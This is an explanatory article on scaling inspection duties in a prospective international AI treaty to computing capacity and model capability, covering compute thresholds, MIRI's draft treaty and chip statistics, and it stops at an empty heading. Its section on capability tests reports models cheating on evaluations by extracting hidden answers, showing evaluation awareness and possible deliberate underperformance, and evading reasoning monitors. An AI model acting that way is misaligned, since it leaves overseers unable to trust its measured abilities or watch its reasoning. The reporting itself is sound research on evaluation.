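# Scaling inspections in an AI treaty to computing capacity and model capability

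## What does it mean for inspection to follow capacity?

Capacity-scaled inspection is a design for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) in which countries with the most computing power, or the most capable AI models, would report the most and receive the most inspections. Countries with little of either would do little more than file paperwork. No treaty of this kind exists. Proposals range from evaluating powerful models before developers deploy them to halting large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the most detailed draft treaty, advocates a halt.

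Suppose two countries have signed the treaty. One has a single data centre with 100,000 AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running roughly that many in December 2025. The other country has no large site. Australia, Italy and South Korea are in a similar position today, with no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

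In the first country, the data centre's operator tells its government where the site is, who owns it, how many chips of which type it holds and what they are working on. The government passes this report to the treaty's inspectorate. Inspectors visit under standing rules that don't require suspicion of a violation, and they compare the report with what they find. The second country files a short return stating that it has no cluster above the reporting size, and it gets no routine visits. Because that return could be false, other governments would keep watching through satellites and trade records, and inspectors could still come if another party produced evidence of a hidden site.

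### Terms and units

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models, or the hardware that supplies it. Most of it comes from *AI chips*, processors designed to do many simple calculations in parallel. A *cluster* is a set of AI chips housed together or networked to work on one task. In a *training run*, a developer feeds data to a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal values to improve performance. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached.

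Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the *H100-equivalent*. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The conversion depends on the numerical precision chosen. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, compares chips at 8-bit precision where they support it, which makes one Google TPUv7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. A data centre with 100,000 TPUv7s would therefore hold about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Treaty drafters would have to specify one conversion method, or operators would pick whichever made their site look smaller.

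Capacity and training size are linked by simple multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need 900 days for the same job, by which time the resulting model would probably be out of date. So the hardware a country holds limits what it can practically train, and an inspector can learn something about that limit before training begins.

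*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, gives a further reason to start from compute. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, and algorithms and data take up very little physical space. The paper covers "large-scale" activity, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and it counts all the chips a single entity controls together, wherever they are. It suggests that a practical cut-off might be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. MIRI's draft sets its threshold at far smaller clusters, in keeping with its aim of a halt.

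### Three bases for inspection duties

The simplest rule would give every party the same forms and the same number of visits, so none could complain of being singled out. But under this rule, an inspectorate able to make 1,000 visits a year would make about five to each of the 193 members of the United Nations, and the United States would get as many as a country with no AI data centres.

Inspections could also depend on political status. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and did not oblige them to accept inspections. Every other party must place all its nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Giving the United States and China a similar privilege in an AI treaty might make it easier for the two governments to sign, but it would exempt about 82%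 of the AI compute acquired since 2022, going by the national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A capacity rule attaches the duty to the hardware, whoever has it. A small country that lets a foreign firm build a 100,000-chip data centre takes on the site's duties, and loses them if the site closes. A capability rule instead attaches the duty to the model, and a model's capability does not always match the computing capacity behind it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal values set in training) than xAI's Grok 4 but comparable results on several benchmarks. Another drawback of a capability rule is that nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists.

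Scaling inspections to capacity makes sense if the danger grows with capacity. For rules about training frontier models it mostly does, because only large clusters can do the work in useful time. This is much less clear for rules about using existing models. Baker and colleagues concede that deployment may not need to be large to be dangerous, and most of the verification methods they review would miss a frontier model running on a few chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will also be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors must cover small sites too.

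### The four claims inspectors must check

Baker and colleagues break verification into four claims about a country. Applied to the one with 100,000 chips, they are:

1. **Declared uses are accurate.** The operator really did the training or deployment it reported. Inspectors might re-run samples of the reported training and see whether the results match.
2. **Declared uses comply.** An honest report can still describe a violation. The operator may have deployed a model without a required approval, for instance, or trained it on prohibited biological sequence data.
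3. **Known clusters have no undeclared uses.** Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did, perhaps from power meters, and compare it with the reports. If the chips could have performed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the quarter and the reported jobs add up to 2 × 10²⁶, the operator has a third of the total to explain, whether as idle time or as something else.
4. **There are no hidden clusters.** The country has no other large collection of chips, either in a separate building or in an unreported part of a data centre that inspectors already know.

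If all four claims are true, the country cannot have broken the rules with large-scale compute unless it ran half of a forbidden project on unreported time at a declared site and the other half at a hidden one, with each half too small to count. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the size that the overall rule prohibits.

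A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If, for illustration, inspectors had a 90% chance of catching false reports, forbidden uses and unreported jobs, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the whole system would offer roughly a 30% chance of detection. Extra visits to declared sites would barely change that.

Only part of the inspection work grows with declared capacity. Checks on accuracy, compliance and unreported use all start from a list of declared clusters, so a country that truthfully declares no clusters creates none of this work. More chips mean more training runs to sample, more models to test and more computing time to reconcile. Because inspectors can rely on samples, this work need not grow in proportion to capacity.

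Searching for hidden clusters is different because the difficulty depends on the size of the territory, the electricity available, the number of chips that could have arrived without a record and the government's skill at concealment. Declaring zero clusters reduces none of these, and a successful cheat would make the same declaration. Trade through Malaysia shows why inspectors might need to examine a country closely for reasons other than its declared clusters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

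The separation is not total. Hidden clusters inside known data centres are a problem mainly for countries with many data centres, so that part of the search does grow with declared holdings. Inspectors who check that chips are still at their declared locations will also notice when some are missing, which helps protect countries far from the site, although this won't reveal chips that were never declared.

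How closely inspections need to follow computing capacity depends on what the agreement prohibits. If a government only has to show that a particular model passed its safety tests before release, inspectors need to confirm which model it is and how it performed. They don't need to search for hidden clusters, because it doesn't matter what else the country has trained. A halt on large training runs applies to the whole country, so inspectors do need to search, and a single hidden cluster could defeat the halt. A rule that every frontier model must undergo evaluation is milder than a halt but raises a similar problem, because inspectors have to check for models the country hasn't declared.

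The checks at declared sites are not ready for use either. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also expect that operators could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more research, though interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner.

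### Where the compute is

Epoch AI's latest national estimates, published on 27 October 2026, are based on customs records and domestic chip production. Of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving 18% for all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

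The Chinese figure is the least certain. An older count by Epoch AI, based on known clusters as of May 2025, gave China 15%, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such numbers as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is out of view. The amount of smuggled compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. The median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, which is about 12% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's report. Across the full smuggling range, the share would run from about 9% to 17%. China ranks second in the world on any of these numbers, but an inspectorate that relied on official sales records could miss a large part of the country's compute.

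Very few countries would reach the upper levels of a capacity-scaled system. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the single cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. If the drafters set the threshold for the top level at the size of New Carlisle, no European country would reach it on present public evidence. Even a large Chinese site might fall below that threshold. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. The heaviest duties would fall on the United States, on China if the threshold were low enough, and perhaps on a few countries that host large foreign-owned sites. Whether the United States and China would accept these duties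 is a political question.

The list would change, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Australia and France both have plans for gigawatt-scale projects. A threshold that covers two countries now could cover many more within a few years if nobody revised it.

Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter. This should make inspection easier to organise, since a few companies could supply most of the declarations. But the owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. American cloud companies also often build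 data centres outside the United States. To check one training run, inspectors might need permission from the government of the country where the chips are, access from the company that owns them and records from the developer that rented them.

Much of the hardware has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total, and concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use much of their compute to recommend content and choose advertisements. Inspectors who went strictly by capacity would spend part of their time confirming that very large clusters were doing ordinary work. They could not safely skip those clusters, because an owner could reassign the chips to a training run.

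## Which quantity should set the level of inspection?

A treaty that scales inspections to capacity needs a trigger, a quantity that moves a site or country to a higher *inspection level* (a set of reporting and access duties) when that quantity passes an agreed value. There are five plausible candidates. Three describe hardware: installed chip capacity, electricity supply, and the chips' memory and networking. The other two are the compute used in a training run and the measured capability of the resulting model.

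| Trigger | How inspectors would measure it | Who else could check it | When it gives warning | How a party could understate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity | Count the AI chips and multiply by their rated speed | Chipmakers and exporters, from sales records | When chips arrive, usually months before a new model exists | Leave chips off the list or divide them among several owners |
| Electrical power | Read meters and grid-connection permits | Grid operators, and other governments by satellite | During construction | Generate power on site or blame the load on another industry |
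| Memory and networking | Add up the chips' memory and trace the links between them | Equipment suppliers, in part | When engineers fit out the site | Add cables after the inspectors leave |
| Training compute | Multiply chips, speed and time, or estimate from the model's size and data | Cloud companies that rent out the chips | Before the run, if the developer declares its plan | Split one run into several or log part of it as ordinary use |
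| Model capability | Run the model on agreed tests | Independent evaluators with access to the model | Once at least a partly trained model exists | Submit a weaker version or train the model to do badly |

### Chips, power and cables

Chip capacity is the best hardware measure for setting the level of inspection, because advanced chips are expensive and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at linking several sites into one training system, but the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors with access to a site could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras.

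Later, inspectors might confirm a chip's location remotely by having a server send the chip a query and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before this method works.

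Electricity gives the earliest warning, since a large site needs a grid connection before it can run any chips. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. But newer chips do more calculations per watt, so an inspection threshold fixed in megawatts would allow more computing capacity with each hardware generation. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power readings alone could identify forbidden training at a known site if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. Power seems more useful for finding sites than for ranking them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, uses it to find sites, alongside supply-chain records and whistleblowers.

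A chip count is the same for 10,000 linked processors as for 10,000 isolated ones, although only the linked ones can efficiently train a large model. Chips constantly exchange numerical updates during training, but mostly send out text when they answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would have enough bandwidth for text but too little for training updates. A treaty could assign a site with such limits a lower level of inspection. However, an operator could recable the site between visits, so inspectors would have to seal or monitor the connections.

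The amount of memory at a site determines which models it can run, and a limit on memory could also help against training that a developer spreads over many small sites. But such a limit does little to keep models off small machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, has about 120 billion parameters, which take up 60 gigabytes at four bits each and so fit in the 80 gigabytes of a single H100.

### Units of capacity

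A treaty needs a single conversion method because a machine's speed depends on the number format used to measure it. In July 2026, Huawei exhibited a machine with 1,024 AI chips. Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, a Chinese newspaper report, gives its speed as 1 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations a second) with 8-bit numbers and 2 exaflops with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. If the treaty set a trigger at 1.5 exaflops without naming a number format, the machine would be below it when measured with 8-bit numbers and above it with 4-bit numbers.

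China's official national total has the same problem on a larger scale. On 21 April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said the country had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" as of the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The article does not give the number format. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, specifies 16-bit numbers, which makes the total about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the figure were for 8-bit numbers, it would represent only about half as much hardware.

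The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compares the total of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. Most of the headline's 6,000-fold difference comes from comparing unlike things. The Top500 uses a more demanding calculation, and the article estimates that the total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by that standard, which accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. The remaining factor of roughly 400 to 700 arises because the ranking lists only the machines that owners submit, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced ones.

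The official figure, converted to H100-equivalents, is close to the Chinese total of about 2 million implied by Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate. That is mildly reassuring, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two figures have different dates and the ministry's announcement doesn't make clear whether it counts smuggled chips or older, slower ones. The official total also grew 177% in a year, reaching 2,185 exaflops by the end of June, according to Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026).

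Drafters must also choose between peak speed and achieved speed. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese government research institute, finds that use of AI data centres varies widely, especially among those built by local governments and state-owned firms. A half-idle centre achieves far less than its peak speed, but its owner could start using the idle chips the next day. Peak speed is therefore the better basis for an inspection level. Inspectors can calculate it from the chip count, and an operator can't lower it by running the chips slowly during an inspection. Inspectors still need achieved speed to work out how much compute a particular training run used.

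The treaty would also need to list the chips that count toward computing capacity. If it included every processor, ordinary office servers and gaming computers would dominate the figures. If the list were narrow, manufacturers might design chips to fall outside it, much as Nvidia did in 2022 when it made the A800, a chip with slower links, for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

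China may find it easier than the United States to declare its national computing capacity. CGTN reports that a national monitoring platform already connects 1.37 million petaflops of capacity, about 73% of the official total. The United States publishes no such total because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it in different ways.

### Where training compute falls short

Training compute has the advantage of describing a particular project rather than a building. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, sets out two ways to measure it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their achieved speed and the time they run. The parameter method uses the model's design. For standard language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces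 of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chip records showed 9 × 10²⁴, inspectors could ask the developer to explain the difference.

Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before deployment. A developer can estimate this compute before training starts, and a cloud company may be able to confirm it without seeing trade secrets. But Erben and colleagues find that its link with capability has weakened, because developers now improve models in several ways that the compute used in the initial training run doesn't capture.

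In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever worked. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which looks a lot like ordinary use of the model. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing a deployed model's parameters, unless a written exception applies. That rule would cover reinforcement learning if operators report it honestly, but a dishonest operator could record the attempts as customer traffic. This loophole matters because reinforcement learning has probably driven much of the recent progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up in progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

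Developers can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute for each answer (*inference* compute), which does not add to the training total. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model's training total excludes the compute used to train the stronger one. Smaller sites can be enough for these methods. CAICT says that pre-training a large model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while centres with hundreds of petaflops (a few hundred H100-equivalents, if CAICT means 16-bit numbers) can fine-tune smaller models and run finished ones.

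Anyone who downloads a model with *open weights*, meaning published parameters, acquires its capability without using any training compute. How much capability they acquire depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In April 2026 The Star, citing a Stanford report, said the performance gap between leading Chinese and American models had largely closed. Both sources compare countries rather than open and closed models, so this evidence is indirect. But Chinese developers have published the weights of several of their strongest models, including DeepSeek-R1, so a lag of months rather than many years seems likely. A government with no training programme could then have a model not far behind the frontier without triggering inspections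 based on training compute.

Even at a leading developer, capability has recently grown faster than compute alone would explain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

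### Can a capability test carry the weight?

A capability trigger would avoid this drift because it measures something closer to the danger. If governments fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, they can test whether a model is good at them, however little compute went into it. Developers already attach duties to the results of such tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's scale, and describes the extra safeguards OpenAI applied.

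A treaty would need numbers that rival governments could agree on, and current tests don't reliably provide them. METR expresses capability as a *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tried with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

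| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Under a treaty that raised the inspection level at 50 hours, Sol would fall below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it otherwise. The American government would therefore have an obvious interest in the scoring rule.

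Capability would be hard to measure even without cheating. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to establish an upper limit. In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Harder tasks help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,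 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with an adapter specific to its developer, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. Results also vary by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee finds that Astra leads Epoch AI's overall index by 166 to 164 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. If the treaty were mainly concerned with software engineering ability, inspectors relying on a single overall score could inspect the wrong developer.

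Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data show much weaker performance on real research. Some figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models. Such exaggeration is tolerable in an inspection trigger because it usually leads only to an unnecessary visit, whereas understating capability is worse because a dangerous model would escape scrutiny.

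Tests are more likely to understate a model's capability if the model can recognise them, because it could deliberately do badly or its developer could train it to. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Automated review of a model's written reasoning is a partial defence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how such a review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. This defence may not work for long, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading that sort of monitoring in some tests.

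Inspectors would also need to know that they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside secure hardware that confirms the parameters match those the developer uses, though they warn that current chips may not withstand a determined government. This check would not cover models the developer never submits. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. If testing began only at release, the level of inspection could stay too low during the months when a company was already using its strongest model internally.

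### Letting either trigger raise the level

Compute triggers are easier to verify, but capability triggers are more closely tied to the danger, so a sensible treaty would let either one raise the inspection level. A site's chip capacity would set its starting level before any training began. A planned training run above an agreed size would raise that level, as would a strong capability test result for any model the site trained or ran. A low reading on one of these measures would not lower the level set by another.

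Under this rule, a 100,000-chip cluster would start at a high level of inspection even if it only selected advertisements. A laboratory with 500 chips would start at a low level, but would move up if it fine-tuned a model that proved highly capable at cyberattacks. To allow for the uncertainty in capability tests, inspectors could act on the upper end of the estimate, but they would need a sensible cap. Sol's upper bound is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, and using such numbers without a cap would put almost every frontier model on the highest level.

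The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as benchmark results. The Act lets a developer argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the compute threshold. A treaty between rivals should probably be stricter, since a country could otherwise use a doubtful test result to escape inspections that its hardware would justify.

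A rule that uses both computing capacity and model capability catches more dangerous projects than either measure alone, but perhaps fewer than multiplying their miss rates would imply. If a compute check missed 30% of dangerous projects and a capability test missed 40%, the two together would miss only 12%, provided their failures were independent. But the failures would be correlated, because a government that hides a cluster will also hide the model it trains there.

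The rule also cannot deal with open weights after publication. Copies of a capable open model could be on thousands of small machines, and raising the inspection level of every site that held one would be unworkable. The capability test has to come before release, while the developer still has the only copies.

The right balance between the compute and capability triggers depends on the agreement's aim. MIRI's draft relies mainly on training compute, although Scher and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress will make models trained with the same amount of compute more capable. Relying on compute suits a halt, because there should be few new frontier models to test. An agreement that allowed frontier development but required safety tests before release would need to measure capability anyway, and could use the results to set inspection levels.

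## Where should the declaration threshold lie?

The *declaration threshold* is the size above which a country must report a cluster or a training run. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, sets it very low because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think a single success could be catastrophic.

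The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it and get approval before starting, while smaller runs need no report. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP for *post-training*, which is further training of a finished model. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those have open weights, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

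For hardware, a country must declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, exceed this threshold. Chips in separate buildings also count as one cluster if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips work together on one job.

The draft rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Huawei's 1,024-chip machine therefore comes to about 505 H100-equivalents whether the calculation uses its speed with 8-bit numbers (1 exaflops) or with 4-bit numbers (2 exaflops).

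Each country would send the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders, a country would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so that an operator couldn't write off good chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

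### From chips to days

The cluster threshold and the training limits are connected by the formula for training FLOP, rearranged to give time:

time to threshold = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

With 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% of peak speed. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. They reach 10²² FLOP after 631,000 seconds, which is 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP after about two years. The same calculation for larger clusters gives much shorter times:

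| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (report) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | Most clusters of this size that could exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 1,070,000 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 171,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 17,100 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 1,710 |
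| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 171 |

The last column gives the maximum possible number of clusters of each size, which is Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents divided by the cluster size. The true number of small clusters is far lower because most chips are in large data centres.

The two-year figure assumes an efficient operator. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. With 8-bit numbers, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% of peak speed, or 20 months at 60%. With 16-bit numbers, they would need ten years at 20%. Frontier training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will exceed a year.

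Someone with 16 undeclared chips could break the reporting rule in about a week but would find it very hard to break the ban, at least with current algorithms. If the ban is set at 10²⁴ FLOP, an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in less than two weeks, so drafters can't leave clusters of that size off the register.

### Is 16 chips too low?

A lower threshold covers more of the clusters that could be used to break the rules, but it also adds sites to find, register and check. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the same team concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.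 If so, the smallest clusters on the register would mostly belong to honest owners, such as universities and small companies.

One online commenter on the draft objected that a limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest known training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 50% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match that, and they would not have enough memory. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter saw no reason to forbid a small cluster that could not repeat such a run within a human lifetime. Even with a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 64 chips would need about 50 years, so the commenter proposed 64 as the limit.

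MIRI replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training limit. The commenter wanted to keep small clusters from matching the frontier, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the draft sets its limit on training 500 times lower. MIRI also preferred to base the calculation on 8-bit numbers, which halves all the commenter's training times.

The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the tenfold allowance for better algorithms is too small for an agreement meant to last decades, unless the agreement also stops most research on them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years and a 500-fold improvement takes less than six. After a 500-fold improvement, 16 chips running for two years could match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from 2025. MIRI's lower threshold would delay the point at which an undeclared cluster could do this.

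The ban itself is less well supported than the arithmetic. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore chose a limit somewhat below the training compute of models that people already use without disaster, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. This reasoning supports a limit below the frontier, but it doesn't show why the limit should be 10²⁴ rather than, say, 3 × 10²⁴, and MIRI calls the numbers its best current guesses.

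### Thresholds for a milder agreement

Existing laws set much higher thresholds than MIRI's proposed ban. The European Union's, at 10²⁵ FLOP, is ten times as high. California's frontier AI law applies from 10²⁶ FLOP, as does New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold in force anywhere came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. That order also used 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and required owners to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the smallest cluster on MIRI's register.

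These laws require developers to report, test or manage risks, but don't prohibit training. If a model falls below a reporting threshold, the government loses information about it, which is bad but can usually be fixed. MIRI's team thinks a dangerous model that falls below a ban's threshold may be impossible to contain.

Baker and colleagues would also set the threshold higher, at thousands of chips used for months, so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller projects. The lower end of their range is close to the European threshold, since 2,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on MIRI's assumptions about chip speed.

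Drafters can work backwards from whatever training limit they choose. Suppose they want any undeclared cluster to need at least two years to reach the limit, as in MIRI's draft. The declaration threshold then rises in proportion to the limit:

| Training limit | Largest cluster that needs two years to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 16 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 160 H100s |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | 1,600 H100s |

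An agreement requiring safety tests for models above 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore start with a declaration threshold of about 1,000 chips and still have some margin. That threshold would exclude nearly all university clusters, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding the clusters it did cover. Drafters could also require declarations at one size and routine inspections only at a larger one, as the chemical weapons treaty does. MIRI's draft instead makes every registered cluster subject to monitoring.

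### How better algorithms erode the line

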